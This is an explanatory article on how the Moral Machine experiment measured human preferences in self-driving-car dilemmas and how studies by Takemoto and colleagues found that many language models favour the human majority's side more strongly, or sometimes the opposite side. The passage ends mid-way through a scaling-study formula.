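# How language models exaggerate majority moral preferences in dilemma studies

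## How the Moral Machine experiment measures human moral preferences

Researchers compare the moral judgments of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with those of people. For this they need questions that many people have already answered. One large source is the Moral Machine experiment, an online study in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the results in *Nature*. Models often take the side that most people took on these dilemmas, but they take it far more uniformly. How well the evidence supports that finding depends on how researchers convert the human answers into numbers.

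In one dilemma from the paper, a self-driving car's brakes fail just before a crossing. If the car stays on course, it kills three elderly pedestrians (a woman and two men) who have stepped out against a red light. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). Respondents must choose one of the two outcomes.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 people would spare the passengers (an invented figure), and that a model given the same dilemma 100 times spares them every time. The model would get a perfect score on majority agreement, the share of questions on which a model picks the option that most people picked, but it would not reproduce the 80-20 split. A model that spared the passengers 80 times and the pedestrians 20 times would match both the majority choice and the split.

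Direction is the side that people or models favour, and strength is how much they favour it. Spread is how much answers to the same question divide between the options. Exaggeration means favouring the same side as the human majority, but more strongly or with less spread than people do.

### The 2018 experiment

Awad and colleagues launched the Moral Machine website on 23 June 2016, and their paper uses answers collected up to 20 December 2017. By then, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions in ten languages. Every dilemma was a forced choice between two options, with no way to abstain or call them equal.

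Each session had 13 dilemmas. Each side of a dilemma had one to five characters from a set of twenty, which included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, executives, athletes, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Users saw pictures and could click a button to read a description.

What varies between the two sides is an attribute, and the experiment had nine. Six of them are primary, in the sense that each had dilemmas of its own, two per session:

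- species (humans or pets)
- number of characters (more or fewer)
- age (younger or older)
- social status (higher or lower)
- fitness (fit or large)
- gender (female or male)

The thirteenth dilemma in a session was entirely random. For an age dilemma, the website selected up to five pairs of characters, each pair matched in gender but different in age, and put the younger characters on one side and the older ones on the other. The dilemma with the elderly pedestrians is consistent with this method. For a number dilemma, the website put the same group on both sides and added one to four characters to one side.

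Dilemmas of every type also had three other attributes. Intervention is whether a group dies because the car stays on course or because it swerves. Relation to the vehicle is whether the group consists of passengers or pedestrians. Law is whether pedestrians are crossing on green, on red, or at a crossing without a signal. With these included, there are roughly 26 million possible dilemmas, so a user would almost never see the same one twice.

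### The average marginal component effect

With so many possible dilemmas, counting votes one dilemma at a time would not get far. Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis instead, a survey method that varies several features at random and then estimates how much each contributes to the choice. The result for each attribute is its average marginal component effect, or AMCE: the change in the probability of being spared when that attribute changes, averaged over all the others. For age,

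AMCE = P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older),

where both probabilities are averages over everything else that varied. The averaging is fair because the website assigned the rest at random. The younger group was in the car as often as the older group was, and in the path of the car as often too. In one respect the draw was uneven, since dilemmas without a crossing signal came up more often than dilemmas with one, and the researchers corrected for this by weighting the answers.

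The sign of an AMCE gives the direction of a preference and its size gives the strength. It also has a simple relation to the split in the answers, which follows from the layout of the data. In the files that accompany a later test on language models, *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), each dilemma takes up two rows, one per group, with a 1 for the group that was saved and a 0 for the other. The files follow the format of the original experiment. Now take dilemmas in which one side is always younger and the other always older, and let p be the share of decisions that spare the younger side. The rows for younger groups then average p. The rows for older groups average 1 − p, since sparing one group means killing the other. The difference is

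AMCE = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

An AMCE of 0 means an even split, 0.6 means an 80 to 20 split, 0.9 means 95 to 5, and 1 means unanimity. The human value of 0.49 for age therefore means that nearly three quarters, rather than half, of the decisions spared the young.

Awad and colleagues plotted the nine human values in a bar chart, and gave the number for age in the text and the number for intervention in the supplement. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine to two decimal places. The last column below converts each value using p = (1 + AMCE) / 2.

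| Attribute | Favoured side | Human AMCE | Share of decisions for that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans | 0.58 | 79% |
| Number | More characters | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Age | Younger | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Law | Crossing legally | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Social status | Higher | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fitness | Fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Gender | Female | 0.12 | 56% |
| Relation to the vehicle | Pedestrians | 0.10 | 55% |
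| Intervention | Staying on course | 0.06 | 53% |

Later papers report these values inconsistently. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) gives different human values in different places, with 0.6 and 0.7 for number, 0.3 and 0.4 for law, and 0.1 and 0.3 for gender. The 0.7 may come from an earlier test of this kind, *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), which marked the human preference for number at the effect of four extra characters instead of the mean of 0.51. The difference matters for a weak preference such as gender, where going from 0.1 to 0.3 changes the human split from 55–45 to 65–35.

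### Where the conversion needs care

The derivation applies unchanged to five attributes: species, age, social status, fitness and gender. In the dilemmas behind their published values, women always faced men and pets always faced humans. The derivation would fail if the two groups could be the same on the attribute being measured. At some point the website began adding a few such dilemmas, for instance one all-male group against another, but Awad and colleagues left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would have halved the five effects. When both groups are male, a male group survives half the time whatever respondents think about gender. Half of the data would therefore have shown no gender effect, and the AMCE for gender would have fallen from 0.12 to 0.06 without any change in respondents' preferences.

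Number differs in that more characters always face fewer, so 2p − 1 holds for the pooled answers. Those answers come from dilemmas with one, two, three and four extra lives at stake, and people respond to how many there are. The mean effect of 0.51 is about the same as the effect of two extra characters. The 75.5 percent in the table is therefore an average across these dilemmas, not the split on any one of them, and certainly not on five lives against one.

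The three further attributes need the most caution. The researchers estimated the effect of law only from dilemmas with pedestrians on both sides, one group crossing on green and the other on red. They estimated the effect of relation to the vehicle only from dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians with no signal. Every dilemma is a choice between staying and swerving. The two sides therefore always differ on the attribute in the data used to estimate it, so the formula still gives the pooled share, up to the weighting. It does not give the split on a question about law alone, because in nearly every law dilemma the two sides also differ in age, species or another primary attribute.

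An invented respondent might always spare humans over pets, the larger group over the smaller and the young over the old, and follow the crossing signal in every gender, fitness and status dilemma. The signal then decides half of her law dilemmas. In the other half, the group she spares is as often on red as on green, so those answers cancel out. Her AMCE for law is 0.5, even though she follows the signal whenever her other rules don't decide the case. Her AMCE for age is 1. Awad and colleagues likewise expect that dilemmas between groups of similar characters would have raised the effects of all three further attributes. Law and status both have an effect of 0.35 in the table, but the two figures come from different kinds of comparison.

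### Divided people and wavering people

An AMCE of 0.6 for age can arise when 80 people out of 100 always spare the young and the other 20 always spare the old, or when each of the 100 spares the young in eight dilemmas out of ten. Both cases produce the same AMCE because the young are spared in 80 percent of the pooled decisions.

The Moral Machine data make it hard to tell these publics apart, because users rarely saw the same dilemma twice. A session contains two age dilemmas, but their characters, signals and positions differ, so someone who answers them differently may be wavering or may be responding to the details. There is some evidence that any camps do not follow age, gender, education, income, politics or religion. The researchers compared groups on each of these among the 492,921 users whose survey answers they analysed, and no pair of groups favoured opposite sides on any attribute.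 For instance, men and women both leaned towards sparing women, though women leaned further. Users could still be divided within every group, or individual users could be wavering.

Human and model results are awkward to compare because an 80 to 20 split among humans comes from many people, while asking one model the same question 100 times measures something like how much a single respondent's answers vary.

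A third way to reach the same AMCE is for preferences to vary from one dilemma to another. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) reports results for single dilemmas in the Moral Machine data. When users chose between a man and a dog, between 66 and 81 percent spared the man, depending on the crossing signal. When a criminal replaced the man, between 37 and 50 percent spared the criminal. The species value of 0.58, which converts to 79 percent for humans, is therefore an average that includes some dilemmas in which a majority preferred the dog. The paper also reports a new experiment on the same dilemmas, in which 63 to 68 percent spared the criminal. The human split on a fixed question can evidently differ by 15 points or more between samples.

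An AMCE also need not match the size of a majority, or even favor the same side. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 60 would spare a woman over a man if all else were equal, but gender settles only one in ten of their dilemmas. In the other nine they spare women half the time, which makes 55 percent overall. The other 40 people always spare men. The share of all choices that spare women, p, is then 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.33, and the AMCE for sparing women is −0.34. The negative sign indicates a preference for sparing men, although 60 of the 100 people prefer to spare women. An AMCE combines how many people hold a preference with how often it settles their choices, so a minority can determine the sign if its preference settles its choices more often.

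### Differences between countries

The worldwide values also combine responses from different countries. Awad and colleagues computed a separate set of nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar profiles into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories under French influence.

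The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also show a weaker preference than the others for sparing humans over pets, and a stronger one for sparing women and fit people. People in individualistic cultures have a stronger preference for saving the larger group.

Countries differ mostly in the strength of these preferences. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) reexamined the country data for number, age and status and found that the countries agree in direction on all three. Japan has the weakest preference for sparing more people of the 117 countries in the ranking they used, but even there the larger group is preferred on balance. A model whose answers are based only on which side is preferred will therefore treat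 Japan and the United States alike on these attributes, because the two countries differ only in the strength of their preferences.

### The missing neutral option

A more basic objection is that the forced choice created some of these preferences. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that people who must choose between killing men and killing women cannot express the view that gender should not count. They compared the experiment to one that forced people to choose between black and white victims. The answers might reveal a racial bias, but they would not show that people want self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

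In their first study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain said how self-driving cars should be programmed, one attribute at a time. About half, selected at random, had to favor one group, while the rest could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7 percent saved women over men, but 97.9 percent of those offered equal treatment chose it. According to figures from the supplement given by Paulo and colleagues, 96.1 percent saved children over elderly people when forced to choose, but only 22.2 percent did so when they could choose equal treatment, which 77.3 percent preferred. The preference for saving more lives fell less, from 99.6 to 60.0 percent.

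The equal option was flawed because it was the only one that did not mention killing. *How morally egalitarian are we?*, an account of the dispute in the science magazine Cosmos, illustrates the problem by rewording the option as a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray ran a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their features. Support for this option stayed high on gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7). On age, 61.1 percent chose it and 38.8 percent chose to save the young. On number, support dropped to 17.9 percent, and on law, 53.1 percent now preferred to spare those who obeyed the signal. In a third study, 89.9 percent of 993 people preferred a car that considered features of the situation, such as how many lives were at stake, over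 one that also considered age, gender and status.

Awad and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature* with previously unpublished data. After a session, users could open a page with one slider for each of the nine attributes. Each slider started where the user's choices had put it, and the user could move it, including to the middle. Of the 585,531 people who used the page, more than 99 percent moved at least one slider. Even so, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and the lawful stayed strong. When users settled on the middle, they did so for attributes on which the experiment had already found only a weak preference.

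Paulo and colleagues doubt that the sliders measure the same thing as an equal option. People who have just made 13 choices may not want to contradict themselves, and starting the slider at their own verdict encourages them to stay near it. They also note that "equal" could mean either ignoring personal features or choosing at random. A car that chose at random would kill the larger group about half the time, which almost nobody wants. Bigman and Gray's figures also have a weakness, since the share for equal treatment on age fell by 16 points between two studies that differed in wording and recruitment. The case against the forced choice looks solid for gender, fitness and status, less solid for age, and weak for number, at least once the equal option mentions killing.

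Most people who wanted the car to ignore age still had a preference for sparing children. When equal treatment was an option, 77.3 percent chose it. If they had no leaning, forcing them to choose should have split them evenly, and about 61 percent of all participants would have spared the child. In the forced-choice condition, 96.1 percent did. Because Bigman and Gray assigned people to the two conditions at random, this means that nearly everyone who would rather have the car ignore age would also spare the child if made to choose. The forced choice captures the direction of their preference, but not that most participants would rather not choose by age.

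Bigman and Gray's forced-choice results, which they describe as a close match to the Moral Machine, point in the same direction but show much larger majorities. They found 96.1 percent for sparing the young, 99.6 percent for saving more lives and 87.7 percent for sparing women, compared with 74.5, 75.5 and 56 percent converted from the Moral Machine's AMCEs. Part of the reason must be that they asked about one attribute at a time, as a matter of policy, while Moral Machine users judged a particular crash with a signal, a barrier and several characters. Presentation also matters within the Moral Machine, where users who opened the written description showed stronger preferences than users who saw only the pictures. Takemoto's models received only a written description. The human baseline therefore depends on how people are asked, and a model that spares the young 95 times out of 100 exaggerates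 the preference measured by the Moral Machine but almost exactly matches the answers to Bigman and Gray's blunter question.

### Who answered

Participants were self-selected visitors to the experiment's website. About 70 percent were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues describe them as similar to the internet-using, technically minded people who are interested in driverless cars, and warn policymakers against treating the results as a definitive account of what societies prefer.

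The researchers also tested how much the sample's demographic imbalance mattered, but only for the United States. They used census survey data to reweight American respondents to match the population by age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers, and the larger effects barely changed. This suggests that the imbalance had little effect on the US results, provided that participants think like non-participants with the same demographics, which cannot be checked with these data. Women favoured sparing women more strongly than men did, so a gender-balanced sample would probably have put the preference for sparing women somewhat above 0.12.

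### Distance from humans

To compare a model with people on all nine attributes at once, researchers use a single score. They put the dilemmas to the model, compute its nine AMCEs in the same way as for people, and measure how far apart the two sets of values lie. If m₁ to m₉ are the model's values and h₁ to h₉ the human ones, the distance from humans is

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²].

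The measure is the Euclidean distance between a model's nine AMCEs and the human ones, so a lower value means the model is closer to humans. For example, if a model's AMCE for species is 0.9, its difference from the human value of 0.58 adds 0.32², or about 0.10, to the sum under the square root. Takemoto used this measure in the 2024 test and again in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of model size.

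Unlike majority agreement, the distance reflects exaggeration. But squaring removes the sign of each gap, so exaggeration has the same effect on the score as an equally large error in the other direction. On fitness, for example, the human value is 0.16. A model at 0.46 and a model at −0.14 each add 0.09, although the first exaggerates the human preference and the second favors saving the less fit.

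## The Moral Machine test given to 4 and then 52 language models

In 2023 Kazuhiro Takemoto, of the Kyushu Institute of Technology, tested four language models on Moral Machine dilemmas, and he published the results in February 2024. In May 2025 bin Ahmad and Takemoto reported the same test on 52 models, including the first four. Those four date from mid-2023 and the newest of the 52 from late 2024, and later generations have replaced them. In 2026 Takemoto repeated the test on 75 model configurations, including newer ones such as DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, mainly to study the effect of model size.

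### Turning the pictures into text

Takemoto wrote code that generated 50,000 dilemmas by the rules of the 2018 experiment. The models accepted only text, so each dilemma became two short descriptions, labelled Case 1 and Case 2, which state what the car does, who dies and who survives. In Case 1 of the dilemma with the three elderly pedestrians, the car drives on and kills them, and the text describes them as "flouting the law by crossing on the red signal". Takemoto told the models that the zebra crossing spans two lanes, asked "which case is better for autonomous driving" and required one of the two labels as the answer.

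Visitors to the Moral Machine website who never opened the written description saw a picture of a red light, while the models always read that someone was flouting the law. Some of the models' strong preference for lawful pedestrians may come from that phrase.

A model may also favour the answer "Case 1" regardless of what Case 1 contains. This bias cancels out only if each kind of character appears equally often under both labels. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that Takemoto's dilemmas were not balanced in this way, and that with balanced dilemmas some models showed no significant preference on several attributes. This casts more doubt on the small effects than on the large ones, because label bias could hardly make a model spare humans over pets 95 times in 100 unless the humans nearly always had the same label.

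Each model answered each dilemma once, so the test measures strength pooled over thousands of different crashes. It gives little information about spread, which would require putting the same dilemma to a model many times.

### The four models of 2023

Takemoto tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and Meta's open model Llama 2. The GPT models were the fixed versions dated 13 June 2023, and PaLM 2 was the model behind Google's chatbot Bard. For Llama 2, Takemoto used the chat version with seven billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-4 received only 10,000 dilemmas because of its price. All four models ran on default settings, including temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is.

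| Model | Dilemmas | Valid answers | Three strongest preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50,000 | 47,457 (95%) | More people, humans over pets, women over men |
| GPT-4 | 10,000 | 9,502 (95%) | Humans over pets, more people, lawful pedestrians |
| PaLM 2 | 50,000 | 49,989 (nearly 100%) | Pedestrians over passengers, humans over pets, women over men |
| Llama 2 | 50,000 | 39,836 (80%) | More people, higher status, passengers over pedestrians |

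An answer counted as valid if the model clearly chose one of the two cases. Takemoto dropped all other answers and excluded a larger Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, because it gave almost no valid answers. Dropping invalid answers could inflate the results if models decline mostly when they have no clear preference. For GPT-4, the possible error is small. If the missing 5 percent were spread evenly over the attributes and all went against the model's usual choice, an AMCE of 0.9 would fall to about 0.8, still far above the human 0.58 for species. The smaller Llama 2 failed to choose in a fifth of its dilemmas, which is enough to erase or reverse a mild preference.

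Age is absent from the last column of the table, although it has the third-largest human AMCE. Otherwise, the models' preferences broadly resemble people's. Three of the four models clearly favoured humans over pets, and three favoured the larger group. GPT-4 also shared people's preferences on law and social status.

All four models had exceptions. Llama 2 was close to neutral between humans and pets, and slightly favoured men and pedestrians who broke the law. PaLM 2 slightly favoured the smaller group and people of lower status. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 all had a mild preference for sparing less fit people over athletes, whereas humans prefer to spare athletes. Overall, the two GPT models' preferences were closest to those of humans, and PaLM 2's were farthest.

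### What "uncompromising decisions" meant

The best-known phrase in the 2024 paper is that language models "might lean toward more uncompromising decisions" than people, whose inclinations are milder. The phrase summarizes a comparison of AMCEs, not the tone of the answers or any refusal to consider the other side. A model is uncompromising about species if it spares the humans in nearly every crash between humans and pets, whatever the signal shows and whoever is in the car. In the human data, people spare the humans in 79 percent of these crashes.

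Takemoto's evidence that language models exaggerate majority moral preferences was uneven. GPT-4 preferred to spare humans, larger groups and lawful pedestrians more strongly than people did. People only slightly prefer to spare women over men and pedestrians over passengers, but every model except Llama 2 showed these preferences more strongly. Exaggeration therefore describes GPT-4 well, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on some attributes, and Llama 2 least.

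Scimex's *How does AI respond to ethical dilemmas?*, a news summary based on a Royal Society press release, described the models as applying "strict ethical codes". It also said that their decisions to spare humans over pets and women over men aligned closely with human moral principles. On gender, the models match people only in the direction of the preference. People favor sparing women by just 56 to 44, so a model that spares women 70 or 85 percent of the time does not align closely with them.

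### PaLM 2's reasons

PaLM 2 differed most from people, and Takemoto tried to find out why by adding a sentence to the prompt that asked the model to explain its choices. To exclude other considerations, Takemoto selected dilemmas in which both groups were pedestrians, no signal applied and the car went straight ahead.

In the first batch, which concerned fitness, Takemoto looked at cases in which PaLM 2 had saved the less fit group. Many of the explanations did not mention fitness. They often read "Because this will result in the death of fewer people", although both groups were the same size. In the second batch, which concerned number, the model had saved the smaller group. It frequently gave the same reason, although its choice resulted in more deaths.

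Takemoto did not measure how often this happened, but it affects how to read PaLM 2's AMCE for number, which bin Ahmad and Takemoto later gave as −0.3, meaning that the model chose to save the larger group in 35 percent of decisions. Taken at face value, this is a preference for more people to die, yet in its explanations the model endorsed saving more people, as most people do. It may have confused which group dies in which case, since every description names both the dead and the survivors. But random confusion would push the AMCE towards 0, not below it, and consistently mixing up the dead with the survivors would have made the model prefer pets to humans, which it did not. An explanation that a model writes after its choice also need not describe what produced the choice. The safest conclusion is that a negative AMCE can come from something other than a negative preference, which matters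 for the next study because several of its small models had negative AMCEs.

### Fifty-two models

The second study tested 52 models with the same prompt and analysis as the first. They included versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude, and Google's Gemini. The open models included Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Vicuna (which other developers derived from Llama), two Mistral models, Cohere's Command R+ and Microsoft's Phi-3.5. Many of the 52 are successive versions of the same product, so they provide far fewer than 52 independent pieces of evidence.

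The paper describes 50,000 dilemmas as the usual number, but its list of exceptions shows that only 15 of the 52 models answered the full set. Another 36 answered 10,000, and o1 answered 5,000 because of its price. The smaller sets are still large enough to detect effects of the size at issue here. If the primary attributes share 10,000 dilemmas about equally, each gets well over a thousand.

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto call a model's preference disproportionately strong when it has the same direction as the human preference and its AMCE is higher by about 0.3 or more. An AMCE difference of 0.3 is a difference of 15 percentage points in the share of decisions. The margin is harder to reach where people already lean strongly, because an AMCE cannot exceed 1. A model has to reach 0.88 on species, which is a 94 to 6 split of decisions, but only 0.42 on gender, which is a 71 to 29 split.

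The clearest exaggerations are below. The paper gives model values to one decimal place. The human values are the more exact figures listed by Paulo and colleagues.

| Model | Favoured side | Human AMCE | Model AMCE | Human share | Model share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Humans over pets | 0.58 | above 0.9 | 79% | above 95% |
| GPT-4 | More characters | 0.51 | above 0.9 | 75.5% | above 95% |
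| GPT-4 | Crossing legally | 0.35 | 0.6 | 67.5% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | Pedestrians | 0.10 | 0.5 | 55% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | Women | 0.12 | 0.4 | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | Crossing legally | 0.35 | 0.8 | 67.5% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Humans over pets | 0.58 | 0.9 | 79% | 95% |
| o1-mini | More characters | 0.51 | about 1.0 | 75.5% | about 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Women | 0.12 | 0.7 | 56% | 85% |
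| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Pedestrians | 0.10 | 0.7 | 55% | 85% |
| Mistral, Command R+ | More characters | 0.51 | 0.9 | 75.5% | 95% |

GPT-4's values for women and for lawful pedestrians differ from these human figures by slightly less than the 0.3 margin. The paper counts GPT-4o's 0.7 for number as a match because it takes 0.7 as the human value. Against the human mean of 0.51, GPT-4o also exaggerates, favouring the larger group in 85 percent of decisions, compared with 75.5 percent for people.

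GPT-4's score of 0.6 for law probably understates how strictly it follows the signal, because its other preferences settle some of the law dilemmas. If the six primary attributes come up equally often, a model that always spared humans over pets and always spared the larger group would settle a third of its law dilemmas without regard to the signal, and could score at most about 0.67 on law. GPT-4 almost always makes both of those choices and scores 0.6, so it must follow the signal in roughly nine out of ten of the remaining dilemmas. The same effect lowers the human score of 0.35, though probably by less, because people are less consistent about species and number.

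### Weaker and reversed preferences

Models can exaggerate people's preferences, but they can also favour the same side less than people do. The GPT-4o models have an AMCE of 0.2 for age, compared with 0.49 for people, so they spare the young in 60 percent of decisions, while people do so in 74.5 percent. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 was almost neutral on age and on law, and favoured humans over pets by only 0.2.

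Vicuna 7B scored near 0 on gender, age and species, which could mean either that it held balanced views on all three or that it could not follow the dilemmas. GPT-3.5, by contrast, had an AMCE of 0.6 for pedestrians, which shows that it did distinguish between the groups.

Other models favour the opposite side from people. Fitness is the most consistent example:

- GPT-4 and GPT-4o were at −0.1
- Gemini was at −0.3
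- Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku were at about −0.5, which means sparing the less fit in three decisions out of four

The same three Claude models also favoured people of lower status, at −0.3. According to the documentation in *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models*, the status comparison leaves out doctors and criminals, so it mainly compares executives with homeless people. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that the models were protecting groups they treated as vulnerable.

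These reversals look less strange next to Bigman and Gray's results, in which large majorities wanted cars to ignore fitness and status. A fitness AMCE of −0.1 is a 45 to 55 split, which is closer to indifference than the human value of 0.16. The Claude values, however, show a strong preference for the side opposite to the one humans weakly prefer.

On relation to the vehicle, models differed over whether to spare passengers or pedestrians. The three Claude models favoured passengers, at −0.4, and so did Gemini 1.0 Pro. Two early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash were at −0.7, which means they spared the passengers in 85 percent of decisions. All the Gemma models also leaned towards passengers. People favour pedestrians by a majority of only 55 percent, so the models that favour passengers contradict a weak human preference.

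Some small open models also reversed the strongest human preferences. Llama 3.1 8B favoured the smaller group (−0.3), as did two small Gemma 2 models (−0.4). The two smallest Llama 3.2 models leaned towards saving pets over humans. Given PaLM 2's explanations, misreading the dilemmas seems at least as likely a cause as a preference for more deaths.

### How common each departure is

The table below gives a rough count of these departures for the main commercial models, based on the values Bin Ahmad and Takemoto discuss in their text. They do not give a count themselves. "Close" means within 0.1 of the human AMCE, but any preference for the opposite side counts as "opposite", however small the gap. The remaining columns cover gaps larger than 0.1.

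| Models | Stronger | Weaker | Opposite | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (last version) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Exaggeration is the most common departure, accounting for 18 of the 32 values given in the text, and at least 12 of those 18 exceed the human AMCE by 0.3 or more. But six groups of models with nine attributes each make 54 values, so the text omits 22. The exaggerated share of all 54 could be anywhere from a third to about three quarters, depending on how many of the missing values were exaggerated. The lower end seems more likely, because authors tend to write about the values that stand out.

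The count also leaves out the open models, whose results were more mixed. Most of the smaller families outside Llama and Gemma exaggerated the preference for women, at above 0.4, but reversed the preferences on fitness and pedestrians. The three Llama models with 70 billion parameters were close to people on species, at 0.5 to 0.6, and somewhat above them on law, at 0.5. GPT-4 exaggerated human preferences on nearly every attribute the paper discusses. Most of the large commercial models did so on species, and several did so on law and pedestrians too. These data don't support the broader claim that language models in general exaggerate human moral preferences.

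### Distances by family

The median distance from human preferences was 0.9 for commercial models and 1.2 for open models. Counting only the open models with more than ten billion parameters eliminated this gap.

| Family | Versions | Distance from humans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 0.6–0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0.7–0.9 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 5 | 0.9–1.0, but 0.7 for o1-mini |
| Claude | 6 | 0.9–1.0 for 3 Haiku and 3.5 Sonnet, 1.2 for 3 Sonnet and 3 Opus |
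| Gemini | 8 | 0.9–1.1 for 1.5 Pro, higher for 1.5 Flash |
| Llama | 8 | 0.7–0.8 with 70 billion parameters, 0.8–1.6 for smaller ones |
| Gemma | 8 | 1.1–2.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo and Command R+ | 2 | 0.8–0.9 |
| Vicuna and Phi-3.5 | 4 | 1.0–1.6 |

Random choice gives a baseline for these distances. A model that chose at random would have nine AMCEs of 0, so its distance from the human values would be the square root of the sum of their squares. That is about 1.07, or 1.17 if the human value for number is 0.7 instead of 0.51. The typical open model in the study was therefore no closer to people than a random chooser, and neither were Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet.

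The GPT-4o models scored only slightly better than the coin, even though they favoured the same side as people on six of the seven attributes for which the paper gives their values. They lost most of that advantage because their preferences were stronger than people's. A coin, which has no preferences, scores about as badly on this measure as a model would if it took the human side on all nine attributes but exceeded the human AMCE by 0.36 on each.

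A rough calculation from the published values shows that models at similar distances from human preferences can differ from people in different ways. For GPT-4, the six attributes with stated values give a distance of about 0.79, near the top of the GPT-4 family's range. Almost nine tenths of the squared distance comes from preferences that are too strong. For GPT-3.5 in January 2024, the six stated values give about 0.88, and two thirds of the squared distance comes from preferences that are too weak, especially on age. For Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, the distance is 1.24, and more than 70 percent of its square comes from reversed preferences. The GPT-4 family thus comes closest to human preferences, and its remaining distance is the most clearly due to exaggeration.

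### What updates changed

Developers replaced these models every few months, and the second study shows that some preferences changed considerably between versions. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 favoured lawful pedestrians at 0.7, humans over pets at 0.7 and women at 0.5. Later versions were neutral on law, and by January 2024 the preferences for humans and women had both fallen to 0.2. The updates removed the exaggeration on law and gender, but left the preference for lawful pedestrians well below the human value. They also weakened the preference for humans over pets, which had been roughly as strong as the human one.

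GPT-4 hardly changed between March 2023 and January 2024, when its distance of 0.6 was the smallest in the study. The April 2024 version returned to 0.8. With GPT-4o, the preference for women dropped from 0.4 to 0.1, almost exactly the human value, while the preference for lawful pedestrians grew from 0.6 to 0.8.

Newer open models were not reliably closer either. The smallest Gemma model's distance rose from 1.1 to 1.2 and then to 2.0 over three generations. Among the Llama models with seven or eight billion parameters, the distance fell from 1.1 in Llama 2 to 0.8 in Llama 3, then doubled to 1.6 in Llama 3.1.

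The largest swings were in the choice between passengers and pedestrians. A single update moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from −0.7 to 0.7, which means it went from sparing the passengers in 85 percent of decisions to sparing the pedestrians in 85 percent. Gemini's Pro models moved from −0.4 in version 1.0 to 0.7 in version 1.5. People are nearly indifferent on this question, but no version of Flash for which the paper gives a value was close to indifferent. The models' preference seems consistently strong, even though its direction looks almost arbitrary.

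Claude Sonnet changed similarly between versions 3 and 3.5, from −0.4 to 0.5. Its overall distance fell from 1.2 to 0.9, which the authors record as an improvement. Little of that improvement came from this attribute, because the old version was 0.5 below the human value of 0.1 and the new version was 0.4 above it. Claude Haiku went in the opposite direction, from favouring pedestrians in version 3 to favouring passengers in version 3.5.

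## Whether larger models come closer to human strength of preference

Updates did not reliably bring models closer to people, but larger models seemed to be closer than smaller ones. Among the open models that bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested, size and distance from humans had a rank correlation of −0.54. In a January 2026 follow-up, Takemoto tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters and found that larger models were closer to humans.

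Larger models could come closer to human strength of preference in two ways. They might have milder preferences than small models and so exaggerate less. Or small models might often favour the side that most people reject, and larger ones might stop doing so. In the second case, the distance from human preferences could fall even while exaggeration got worse.

### The 2026 scaling study

A configuration is one model in one setting. DeepSeek V3, V3.1 and V3.2 count as three, and a model that can run with or without a "thinking" mode counts twice, so the 75 configurations are not independent. Most are open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. The set also includes GPT and Claude models, whose developers do not disclose their sizes, so Takemoto placed them on the size scale using estimates from a paper about finding errors in clinical notes.

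The prompt was the same as in the two earlier studies. Standard models answered 10,000 dilemmas and the slower reasoning models answered the first 5,000. For each configuration Takemoto computed the distance D from the nine human AMCEs and compared it with the number of parameters, S. The best-fitting curve was

D ∝ S^(−0.10),

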